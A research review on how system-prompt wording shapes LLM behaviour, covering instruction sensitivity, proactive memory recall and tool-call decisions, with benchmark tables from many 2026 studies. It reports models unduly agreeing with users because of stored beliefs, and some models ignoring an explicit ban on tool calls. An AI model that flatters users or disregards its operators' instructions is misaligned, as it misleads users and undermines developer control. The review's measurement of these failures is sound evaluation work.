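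Size is an even poorer guide when the models come from different families. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how far social cues in a prompt sway a model, found the lowest sensitivity in the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, but wide differences among models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, added context and paraphrases, and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each kind of change. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, these drops averaged 4.6 points for Qwen 4B, 6.6 for Qwen 8B and 3.6 for Qwen 32B. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.1, so a frontier model could be more fragile than a small open one.

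### Wording matters most during the transition

The Qwen3.5 study offers a closer check because it measures compliance with instructions to give wrong or altered answers. Farajidizaji and Raina gave each instruction in three wordings. For the science questions, one was "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly", while another told the model to work out the correct option first and then choose a different one. The table shows the standard deviation of the failure rate across the three wordings, in percentage points.

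| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | 2.15 | 0.57 | 12.85 | 6.27 | 2.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.85 | 4.10 | 28.19 | 15.24 | 0.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 20.64 | 13.24 | 20.74 | 8.55 | 0.12 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | 1.84 | 3.93 | 23.86 | 14.65 | 0.66 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 4.68 | 7.39 | 29.76 | 36.89 | 5.33 |
| FinancialPhraseBank | 2.63 | 3.38 | 27.40 | 47.46 | 1.28 |
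| MAWPS | 19.60 | 10.99 | 5.58 | 0.65 | 3.30 |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 17.11 | 11.15 | 6.73 | 5.62 | 1.21 |
| MultiArith | 27.42 | 9.97 | 5.11 | 0.70 | 8.77 |

On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the spread was widest at 4B or 9B, the sizes at which the models were moving from ignoring the instruction to following it. The most extreme case is the 9B model on financial news, where the failure rates for three wordings had a standard deviation of 47.46. The highest and lowest rates must therefore be at least 82 points apart. One wording failed on less than a fifth of the texts and another on more than four-fifths, so a developer who tried only one of them would have badly misjudged the model.

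Wording often made little difference at either end of the range. The 27B model followed all three versions of the ARC-Challenge instruction almost perfectly. The 2B model failed on about 98% of the RACE-Middle questions it could answer, whichever wording it received.

The arithmetic results show that the spread doesn't depend on size alone. On arithmetic, the spread was widest in the 0.8B model, which failed about 60% of the time. On OpenBookQA, the 0.8B and 4B models had almost identical spreads, and their failure rates of 71% and 31% were about equally far from 50%. The arithmetic evidence is weaker because the smallest model could solve only about 16 of the MultiArith problems.

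Random sampling doesn't explain these differences, because the software always chose the most likely token. Some of the models ran on remote servers, where rounding and server load can change an answer even without sampling, but this is unlikely to move a failure rate by tens of points. The failure rate here is the share of different questions a model failed, not the share of repeated runs of one question. A rate near the middle of the scale has room to vary between wordings, but it may not. The 4B model failed on 25% of the MAWPS problems it could solve, and that rate varied by less than 6 points between wordings.

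### Separating wording from chance

With random sampling, a model's behaviour can vary both between runs of one prompt and between prompts. The total variance is the sum of the two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

Here p_w is the probability of following the rule under wording w, and p is its average over wordings. The first part is the variation between runs, and the second is the variation between wordings.

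Suppose a developer tries two wordings of the memory rule equally often. The assistant searches 90% of the time with "Whenever the user mentions a person you know, check your memory before replying", and 30% of the time with "Use your memory when people come up". The variances under the two wordings are 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.15. Each rate is 0.3 from their mean of 0.6, so the difference between wordings adds 0.3², or 0.09. The total variance is 0.24, which equals 0.6 × 0.4.

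In this case, the developer should keep the first wording. Doing so removes the variation between wordings and lowers the variation between runs from an average of 0.15 to 0.09. If the rates had been 62% and 58%, the total variation would still have been 0.24, but almost all of it would have come from chance, and choosing between the wordings would hardly have helped.

Separating the effect of wording from randomness between runs requires several runs of each wording. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to changes in the prompt, and the rest to some questions being harder than others. They ran each version only once, so their figure for prompts includes any randomness between runs and is an upper limit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same kind of formula to separate differences between questions from randomness in sampling.

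The proportions also depend on the behaviour measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared the effects of the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the output, and repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 11%. For the amount of output, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. A new wording may therefore change one aspect of behaviour a great deal but have little effect on another, which varies more between samples.

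### Why a small change can have a large effect

One way to explain the sensitivity in the middle is to measure the effect of wording in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Suppose adding an instruction raises the log-odds of the desired behaviour by 2, whatever they were before.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
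|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 38 |
| 0.97 | 0.996 | 2.6 |

A small shift in log-odds changes the probability by approximately the shift multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance given earlier. A slight rewording that adds 0.2 to the log-odds raises the probability by about 5 percentage points if it starts at 0.50, but by less than 1 point if it starts at 0.97. If this account is right, a model with a probability near 0.50 varies the most between runs and is also the most sensitive to wording.

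The best direct evidence for a constant shift comes from hints rather than instructions. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with or without a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". Other hints named a friend or a professor instead. For each model, they chose 800 questions and suggested answers so that the model's probability of picking the suggested answer without a hint ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1. They sampled 500 answers per question in each condition from Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, and 200 from SmolLM3 3B.

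On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about the same amount for any initial probability between 0.1 and 0.9. When Guo and colleagues fitted the log-odds with the hint against those without it, all the slopes were between 0.9 and 1.1, where 1 means a constant shift. Even the dog's opinion added at least 2 to the log-odds on average in Qwen and Gemma. The effect varied widely between questions, but when the dog's opinion had a strong influence on a question, the friend's usually did too.

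Applying this to system-prompt instructions is an inference, because the hints were in the user's message, with no system message, and the models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters. The shift was constant only for starting probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the example that starts at 0.02 goes beyond the evidence. A hint that an answer was *not* correct, which is more like a prohibition, lowered the log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, but the effect varied more across starting probabilities. An instruction that a weak model can't understand may not shift its behaviour at all.

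Separate evidence suggests that task success follows a similar curve as models grow. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes increasing amounts of a worked solution. Accuracy followed an S-curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The amount of help and the logarithm of model size had additive effects on a model's position along the curve, so more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They tested problem solving, so their results support the shape of the curve but don't show that compliance with a system prompt follows it.

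### Better prompts are also steadier

If a clearer instruction moves a model from the middle of the curve towards the top, it should make the model both better and more consistent. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found this association across 132,000 prompts. They had a model rewrite each of 12,000 user-style instructions ten times, with changes such as new phrasing, irrelevant background, vaguer language and typos. Qwen-plus answered the original and rewritten versions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 100.

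Instructions with higher average scores varied less across their 11 versions. The fitted line was mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation, and it accounted for 70% of the differences in mean score. Part of this is unavoidable, because an average close to 100 leaves little room for variation. Low-scoring prompts were not always unstable. Xie and colleagues label those below the median on both quality and variability "Consistent Mediocrity". They call the relationship a scaling law, but it compares prompts on a single model, so it is not evidence that stronger models are steadier.

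The steadier prompts tended to use specialist terms and state explicitly what to do, as in "Validate function parameters" instead of "Check the inputs". When Xie and colleagues rewrote prompts to include these features, the standard deviation of the scores for code writing fell from 12.96 to 7.73, and the mean rose from 77.17 to 83.22. In creative writing, the standard deviation fell by more than half, but the mean also fell, from 78.85 to 72.55.

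### Small error rates over many turns

A model that follows a rule on nearly every turn can still be unpredictable over a whole conversation. If it follows the rule with probability 0.97 on each of ten independent turns, the probability that it never breaks the rule is 0.97^10, or about 0.74. The calculation is the same as for pass^k, with turns of one conversation in place of repeated attempts at one task.

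| Probability per turn | Probability over all ten turns | Variance of the ten-turn result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Over ten turns, the model that is least predictable on a single turn is almost certain to break the rule at least once, while the one that follows the rule 93% of the time has about an even chance of following it on all ten. This could be one reason Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller agents were often at least as consistent as larger ones on tasks with many steps. They themselves suggest that larger models' runs differ because those models have more ways of solving a task.

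Another of their results fits the simple account less well. If variability peaks in the middle, tasks of medium difficulty should produce the least consistent results. On GAIA's three difficulty levels, consistency instead tended to rise or fall steadily as the tasks became harder. With only three levels, a model's results may all have been on one side of the midpoint, which could explain why no peak appeared.

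Turns in real conversations are also unlikely to be independent. If a model with the same 97% adherence rate made all its mistakes in 3% of conversations, the other 97% would have none. One mistake may also lead to more, as in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, where models often continued the pattern when earlier replies had broken the instruction. That would increase the number of later mistakes but not change the chance of a perfect conversation, because the first mistake already rules one out.

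Long conversations also change which improvements are worth making. Raising a model's chance of following an instruction on each turn from 0.97 to 0.99 takes a log-odds shift of about 1.1, the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.75. In a single-turn test, the second improvement looks much larger. Over ten independent turns, however, the first raises the chance of a perfect conversation from 74% to 90%, while the second raises it from 0.1% to only about 6%.

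## Can a prompt make an assistant consult its memory without being asked?

A system prompt can make a capable model recall noticeably more about a user. But the main experiment tested this with requests for memories, so it doesn't show how often the model would have consulted its memory without being asked. Later studies suggest that deciding when to raise a memory is harder than finding it, and that different models make different mistakes under the same instructions.

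### A protocol for unasked recall

The experiment comes from *MemCog*, which researchers at WeChat released in May 2026. Its Proactive Reasoning Protocol is a short system prompt that gives the model three reasons to look in memory when the user has not asked about the past:

- The user mentions a person, place, topic or situation that may connect to something stored.
- The conversation could benefit from historical context.
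- The user's statement may contradict or update a stored fact.

The first is close to the rule in the dinner example. The other two are harder to follow, because "could benefit" leaves the decision to the model, and a model often can't detect that a statement contradicts its memory until it has checked.

Further rules cover what the model does with the results. It should keep following links after the first result, use what it finds without phrases such as "according to my records", and leave out anything irrelevant, outdated or inappropriate. The model makes these judgements itself, and no separate program checks them.

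The protocol works with MemCog's memory store, which has broad categories such as work or relationships, pages within each category, and sections within each page. Links between sections mark related subjects, later events, causes and contrasts. Most memory systems instead answer a search with a flat list of the closest passages. The model can make up to six calls to list the categories, browse one, read a page or follow a link. An assistant planning Priya's dinner could open her page, find the peanut allergy and follow a link to the restaurant incident that led the user to note it.

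### How the benchmark works

To test the protocol, the researchers built ProactiveMemBench, a set of 500 cases in five topic areas. For each topic they created a fictional user, and a language model generated 60 facts about that person. The facts cover things the user does at certain times, ties to people and objects, emotional habits, routines, and chains that take several steps of reasoning to follow. The model then scored how strongly the facts were related and wrote 20 conversations that mention them in passing. Closely related facts went into different conversations, so the assistant would have to connect them across sessions.

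Each case is a short message with three target memories. In one, the user mentions hearing a Debussy piece on the radio, and the targets are a Debussy piece the user is practising, the teacher who helps with tone, and the user's Wednesday practice day.

The assistant lists up to five memories, and a judge model decides which of the three targets are among them. Recall@5 is the share of targets found. For precision, the judge rates each listed memory from 0 to 5 on whether the store supports it and whether it is relevant to the message. Human raters also scored precision, using the same scale. Two annotators checked 125 of the cases and accepted 98.4% of them.

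### What the protocol added

The researchers ran the benchmark on GLM-5.1 with and without the protocol, leaving the linked store in place both times. The table shows Recall@5.

| Type of memory | With protocol (%) | Without protocol (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times and dates | 57.58 | 34.85 | +22.73 |
| Routines | 59.24 | 39.49 | +19.75 |
| People and things | 71.10 | 52.48 | +18.62 |
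| Emotions | 53.43 | 44.61 | +8.82 |
| Several steps of reasoning | 46.03 | 50.79 | −4.76 |
| All | 59.51 | 44.90 | +14.61 |

Precision also fell without the protocol, from 87.58 to 77.81 in the judge model's ratings and from 91.02 to 82.45 in the human ratings. The protocol made little difference on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ordinary questions about past conversations, where the score was 89.83 with it and 89.48 without. A direct question already specifies what to look for, so further prompting to search adds little.

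The reversal on multi-step memories is probably too small to mean anything. Every published score in that category is a multiple of 1/63, which suggests that it rests on 21 questions with three targets each. If so, the model found 29 targets with the protocol and 32 without it. Removing the links between pages made a larger difference, raising multi-step recall to 61.91%, or 39 targets. That result is harder to reconcile with the design, because links should help most with these cases.

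The other memory systems were also instructed to bring up memories proactively, but they kept their usual single search. Recall was 32.75% for A-Mem, 37.50% for Mem0, 45.98% for Zep and 56.52% for HyperMem. MemCog without its protocol did better than A-Mem and Mem0 with their instructions, so the store matters as well as the prompt. Giving the model the entire conversation history, with no memory system, also resulted in 56.52% recall, only three points below the full MemCog system. But each fictional user had only 20 conversations, and a real user's history may not fit in the model's context window.

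### Was the recall really unasked?

The test prompt in the paper's appendix describes the model as a memory retrieval assistant, names the type of memory to look for, gives examples and requests up to five results. In the dinner case, this would be like adding "find up to five memories connected with the people in this message". A model that never searched unprompted could still do well, which probably explains why GLM-5.1 found 44.90% of the targets without the protocol.

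The protocol's benefit may therefore come less from its three triggers than from its advice on how to search. A model told to follow links and build a complete picture should find more, whether it searches on its own or because the test requires it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to send only the user's message and record whether the model opens its memory.

The benchmark also has no cases in which the assistant should not use its memory. Precision penalises invented or irrelevant memories, but it doesn't show whether a relevant one was worth mentioning. The results therefore don't show how often the assistant follows the triggers or how often it uses memory when it shouldn't.

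### The claim about weaker models

*MemCog* links the larger variance of weaker models to the protocol's need for strong instruction following. The paper and its appendices report no variance figures or repeated runs, and the proactive test used only GLM-5.1.

The closest evidence comes from the researchers' tests of three models on LoCoMo, where the protocol added 0.35 points for GLM-5.1, 0.82 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1-mini. These are single scores on questions that explicitly ask for a memory, so they don't show how consistently the models would follow the triggers. The claim may reflect what the researchers saw while building the system. It is plausible for a model that follows the protocol about half the time, but not for one that ignores it.

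The paper gives two sets of results for GLM-5.1 without the links, which is an accidental clue to how repeatable its results are. LoCoMo is 85.90 in one table and 83.04 in another, and proactive recall is 53.82 and 55.32 respectively. These could be separate runs or an error. Either way, the differences are much smaller than the 14.61 points that the protocol added to recall, so that gain is probably real for this model and this test.

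### When the memories are already in the prompt

An assistant doesn't have to search for the user's memories if the software puts them in its system prompt. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts that users have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which suggest that these products usually add a fixed set of saved facts at the start of each conversation. The instruction then has to tell the assistant when to use a memory rather than when to look for one.

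Two test prompts in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tell the model to apply stored rules without being asked. They introduce memories in the formats of Mem0 and LangMem, two widely used memory tools. The Mem0 version adds "even if the current request doesn't cue them". Such an instruction guards against forgetting a peanut allergy, but it could also encourage the model to bring up stored facts where they don't belong.

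Pulipaka and colleagues measured that second problem in 18 models, with an average of ten memories in the system prompt. In one case, a user who fears deep water after nearly drowning asks for visually stunning documentaries about deep-sea exploration. Models brought up the phobia and warned the user instead of just recommending films.

The benchmark has 200 cases that test for this kind of leakage from one part of a user's life into another. Another 200 test whether stored beliefs make the model agree with the user when it should give an objective answer. In the remaining 100, a good answer needs the memory. A case in the first two groups counts as a failure if any of three replies misuses a memory, and a case in the last group does if a single reply doesn't make full use of the relevant memories.

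| Model | Leakage (%) | Undue agreement (%) | Helpful memory not fully used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |

The median failure rate across all 18 models was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for undue agreement. The researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that made other models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often the problems occur in everyday use. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaked little, but they also failed to use memories that would have helped. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as little as Llama 3.3 and almost never failed to use a helpful memory, so a model can avoid leakage without ignoring the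 user's history.

Larger models did not leak less than smaller ones. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters leaked at similar rates, and the larger of two open OpenAI models leaked more than the smaller one.

The three replies per case also show how much results vary between runs, which MemCog does not show. Llama 4 Maverick leaked in 32.0% of cases on one try and in 59.0% on at least one of three. The rate rose from 52.0% to 79.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 1.5% to 4.0% for GPT-5.2. In many cases, the same model with the same prompt and memories misused a memory on one run but not on another.

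### Can better wording prevent misuse?

Pulipaka and colleagues first changed the general style of the system prompt, testing five models on a subset of 50 cases with prompts modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The failures persisted under all three styles. GPT-5.2 unduly agreed in 58% of cases with each style. The effect of style on leakage differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked in 38% of cases with the ChatGPT and Gemini styles and 50% with the Claude style, while Grok 4.1 Fast leaked in 74% with the ChatGPT style and 64% with the other two.

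Explicit rules about memory are a better test of what a prompt can do than instructions about general style. One prompt told the model to personalise every response, and another told it to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary. Each reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. An automated optimiser produced a prompt that balanced the two better. It separates memories into three groups: those that bear directly on the question, those that should affect only the tone, and those to ignore. It also warns against treating the user's opinions as facts.

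Even this prompt did not carry over well between models. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick still had high rates of undue agreement. A developer who wrote the rules for one of the first two models and then used the same prompt with one of the others could lose much of the benefit.

Filtering the memories before the model sees them can also remove useful ones. When the researchers admitted only memories whose text was very similar to the question, leakage fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, because a useful memory often doesn't resemble the question.

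### Deciding whether a reminder is due

A good assistant has to act on a memory at the right moment and otherwise leave it alone. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the ability to carry out an intention at the right future time. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with remarks from the user instead of rules in a system prompt. In one example, the user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things and later announces that they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello without being asked.

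Some versions add an unrelated request to the message that should prompt the reminder. In others, the user has already dealt with the problem, so the assistant should say nothing about it. The table shows how often each model responded correctly.

| Model | Reminder due (%) | Reminder due, with another request (%) | No reminder due (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 49.8 | 13.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 92.8 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
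| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

The newer GPT models gave more of the reminders that were due, but also more unnecessary ones. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning missed almost no reminders in the simplest cases, but gave unnecessary ones in more than half of the cases where the problem was already solved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such models may be following a shallow habit of always reminding. Reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause in GPT-5.2, since the model correctly stayed silent about as often without reasoning.

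An extra request lowered success rates most in the weaker models. It halved GPT-4.1's rate and cut Qwen3 32B's by almost three-quarters. The spelling question about "hors d'oeuvres" creates the same difficulty for the memory assistant.

Searching memory doesn't always help. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% overall with the whole conversation in view and 51.6% when it relied on a similarity search. In three of the five categories, more than 94% of the trigger messages shared no meaningful words with the fact the assistant should have recalled. "I've arrived" doesn't resemble a remark about a cello, so even an assistant that obeys a rule to check its memory may fail to find the relevant fact.

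### The same instructions, different mistakes

PM-Bench tests whether an agent carries out delayed intentions over a simulated week of 80 steps. Its system prompt tells the agent to carry out tasks at the right time without reminders, follow the latest instruction when plans change, and check a clock or calendar when necessary. The prompt permits the agent to act when unsure. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on five models, first with no memory system and then with their own, PRO-MEMORY.

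| Model | Missed, no memory system (%) | False alarms per 100 steps | Missed, PRO-MEMORY (%) | False alarms per 100 steps, PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.5 | 24.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.7 | 57.5 | 32.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 23.8 | 37.0 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.9 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 10.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.2 | 22.5 | 40.7 | 5.0 |

Without a memory system, Haiku missed fewer tasks than the larger Sonnet but raised 46 false alarms during the week, compared with Sonnet's 18. It may simply have acted more often when unsure, as it was permitted to do. A score based only on completed tasks would have ranked Haiku higher.

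PRO-MEMORY keeps a list of unfinished intentions with the evidence for each. When something new happens, it has the model judge separately whether an intention is due, and it removes a one-off task from the list once the agent has acted. This cut both kinds of error in every model and reduced Haiku's false alarms to six. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement for the two Claude models, because their version also learned from graded feedback after each simulated day. In repeated runs on three models without that feedback, the system still beat the best alternative by an average of about two points on the benchmark's main score.

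That main score, Set-F1, combines missed tasks and false alarms, and 100% means neither occurred. Zhao and Wu used it to test small models on the same simulated week in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026). Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored only 4.2% without a memory system. When ordinary code kept track of the intentions and the model answered only narrow questions about them, it scored 66.2%, almost the same as the much larger DeepSeek-Chat working alone (67.7%). The small model's weakness was therefore largely in keeping track of everything at once.

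Larger models did not always do better here either. Qwen3.5-4B beat the older Qwen3-8B by 57.4% to 39.8% without a memory system and by 70.1% to 57.2% with the new one. Zhao and Wu attribute this to the newer model being designed to work as an agent.

### Finding the memory and choosing the moment

In *MemoProAgent*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two parts of the problem. Their assistant watches video from a wearer's point of view and has access to a synthetic record of the wearer's past year. It passes a clip only if it speaks exactly once, at the right time and with the right content. For example, when the wearer is in a shop, it might remind them that they finished the sparkling water yesterday.

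In a controlled test on 150 clips, the researchers kept the system prompt the same and varied the evidence. They supplied either the correct memory or standard search results, and did so either throughout the clip or only when a reminder was due.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-5.3-Chat (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory, at the right time | 96.0 | 77.3 |
| Correct memory, throughout | 38.0 | 26.0 |
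| Search results, at the right time | 15.3 | 7.3 |
| Search results, throughout | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The first row shows that both models can write a suitable reminder, although the memory's sudden appearance also signals when to speak. Keeping the correct memory in view throughout removed that cue, and most of the successes disappeared. Poor search results reduced success even further.

With standard search on the full benchmark, the models failed in different ways. Qwen3.8-27B spoke an average of 3.6 times per clip, and more than once in 67.5% of clips. GPT-5.3-Chat spoke an average of 0.6 times per clip and gave the right reminder at the right time in 15.0% of clips, compared with 42.5% for Qwen. An instruction to speak up more might help GPT-5.3-Chat but make Qwen worse.

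Zeng and colleagues improved both models' results by organising the memories around people, objects and events and adding a separate model call, which passes on a retrieved memory only if it judges that the memory justifies an interruption. The share of clips with exactly one correct reminder rose from 7.0% to 37.5% for Qwen and from 10.0% to 38% for GPT-5.3-Chat. On 150 clips with no relevant memory, Qwen wrongly spoke in 77.3% with standard search and 15.3% with these changes.

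The assistant also needed to see what it had already said. When the researchers hid its earlier reminders, its success rate on a sample of the clips fell from 37.3% to 8.0%, a larger drop than when they removed the extra judgement call. Similarly, a rule to mention Priya's allergy only once is of little use if the software drops the earlier reminder from the conversation.

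## Can a prompt tell a model when to call a tool and when to hold back?

A system prompt can easily change how often a model calls its tools, but it is much less effective at limiting those calls to when the model needs them. Instructions to make fewer calls usually remove necessary calls along with wasteful ones, and a sentence that reduces one model's accuracy by a fifth may have no effect on another's. Prompts seem to work better when a rule depends on something visible in the user's message, such as a request for a share price, than when the model has to judge its own ability.

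Searching a memory is one kind of tool call. An assistant may also have a calculator, a web search or a program that runs code. A model under-triggers when it misses a call it should have made, and over-triggers when it makes a needless one.

### Five instructions, from "mandatory" to "do not use any"

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced When2Tool, the benchmark that tests such instructions most directly. It has 18 small environments, each with its own tools and tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to add 20 and 20 or name the capital of France, while a hard one might involve numbers in the trillions or the date of a treaty that exists only in the benchmark's database. Without tools, the six models in the study solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

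Four of the models were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Each model was tested with five system prompts. One required tool use, one gave no instruction about when to use tools, one allowed tools "only if necessary", one described them as expensive and instructed the model to use them sparingly, and one banned them. The main results cover 2,250 tasks from the 15 environments that don't require a chain of dependent steps.

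With no instruction, the models called tools far too readily. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. Adding "only if necessary", without any criterion for judging necessity, changed very little. On average, the models made 0.06 fewer calls per task and lost 1.0 point of accuracy. Qwen3-4B reacted more than most, but its calls fell only from 2,118 to 1,852.

Asking for sparing use had a much larger effect, which varied greatly between models.

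| Model | Accuracy, no instruction (%) | Change with "sparingly" (points) | Calls saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2 | −18.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | −18.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | −16.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | +2.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | +1.1 | 0.4 |

Sun and colleagues compare difficulty levels by dividing the accuracy lost by the number of calls saved per task. On medium tasks, Qwen3-4B made 0.86 fewer calls per task and lost 20.7 points of accuracy, or about 24 points per call saved. It lost 17.3 points per call saved on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

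Part of that difference comes from the tasks themselves, because dropping a call does more damage when the model can't answer without it. The number of calls dropped is better evidence of poor judgement. Ideally, a model would drop calls on easy tasks and keep nearly all of them on hard ones. On average, the six models dropped 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, so they were only slightly selective.

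When told to use tools sparingly, Llama-3.3-70B gained accuracy on easy and medium tasks and lost only 0.5 points per saved call on hard ones. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also gained accuracy, so size is probably not the reason. A more likely explanation is that both models were making many unnecessary calls. Only one of the 15 environments requires two calls per task, so about 2,400 calls would be enough for the whole test. Llama-3.3-70B made 4,377 calls without the instruction and 3,431 with it, which was still more than enough.

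Qwen3-32B provides better evidence that capability helps. It made 0.38 fewer calls per easy task but only about 0.08 fewer per hard task, which is close to what a developer would want. The improvement with size was not gradual, though, as Qwen3-14B lost nearly as much accuracy as the 1.7B model. If a developer wrote the one-sentence instruction for the 32B model and then switched to the 14B model to save money, the instruction would lower accuracy by about 16 points.

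### Even a ban does not stop the calls

An outright ban on tool calls requires no judgement, so it tests more cleanly whether a model follows instructions. The table shows the number of tool calls on 450 further When2Tool tasks, each with three dependent steps.

| Model | No instruction | "Sparingly" | "Do not use any tools" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,180 | 397 | 108 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,719 | 83 | 13 |
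| Qwen3-14B | 1,503 | 496 | 384 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,634 | 832 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,005 | 595 | 639 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 985 | 347 | 385 |

Qwen3-4B obeyed the ban almost completely, while the larger Qwen3-14B made 384 calls despite it. The two Llama models made about as many calls under the ban as when told to be sparing. A developer who needs to be certain that a model won't use a tool should therefore withhold the tool.

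The opposite instruction, which made tools mandatory, also had mixed results on these tasks. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 62.4% to 77.8%, because the model had been making too few calls to complete the chains, but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 82.1% to 76.1%.

### Trading missed calls for needless ones

When2Tool counts calls and correct answers, which mixes two kinds of mistake. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*. They gave Qwen3-4B requests that one of its tools could handle and requests for which it had no suitable tool. They used three styles of system prompt: a short "guarded" one, a neutral one, and an emphatic "directive" one that told the model when it must not call a tool. They also switched the model's thinking mode on and off.

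| Prompt style | Needless calls (%) | Missed calls (%) | Needless, with thinking (%) | Missed, with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 15.7 |
| Neutral | 29.7 | 17.3 | 0.7 | 19.1 |
| Directive | 26.0 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 20.2 |

When the model ran without thinking, the directive prompt led to fewer needless calls than the guarded one but about five times as many missed calls. Ke and colleagues attribute the missed calls to the strong prohibition, which carried over to requests that needed a tool. The directive prompt still led to fewer mistakes of both kinds than the neutral one, so better wording can reduce both, although none of the three styles brought both rates close to zero. The comparison covers only one small model.

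The better prompt depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with the guarded prompt, the directive one makes 8.4 fewer needless calls per 100 requests that need no tool, but misses 11 more calls per 100 requests that do. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the directive prompt is better only when a needless call does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a missed one. For an assistant that might overlook Priya's peanut allergy, the guarded prompt would clearly be safer.

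### Asking the model to decide first

Telling a model to consider whether it needs a tool before it acts might improve these decisions. Sun and colleagues added this step to each of their five prompts. It worked fairly well for Qwen3-14B, which made 28% fewer calls and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy under the prompt with no other instruction. On the three-step tasks, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 21.2% to 55.7%, even though the model made far fewer calls.

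Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models described the calls they intended to make but almost never produced one that the software could carry out. The smaller model scored lower than it had without tools (42.7%, on a slightly larger set of tasks), possibly because its reasoning relied on tool results that it never received.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) first asked four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in a separate step, whether a tool was necessary (yes or no), and then asked the original question. Adding this step changed whether the models called a tool in 18% to 49% of cases, compared with asking the question directly.

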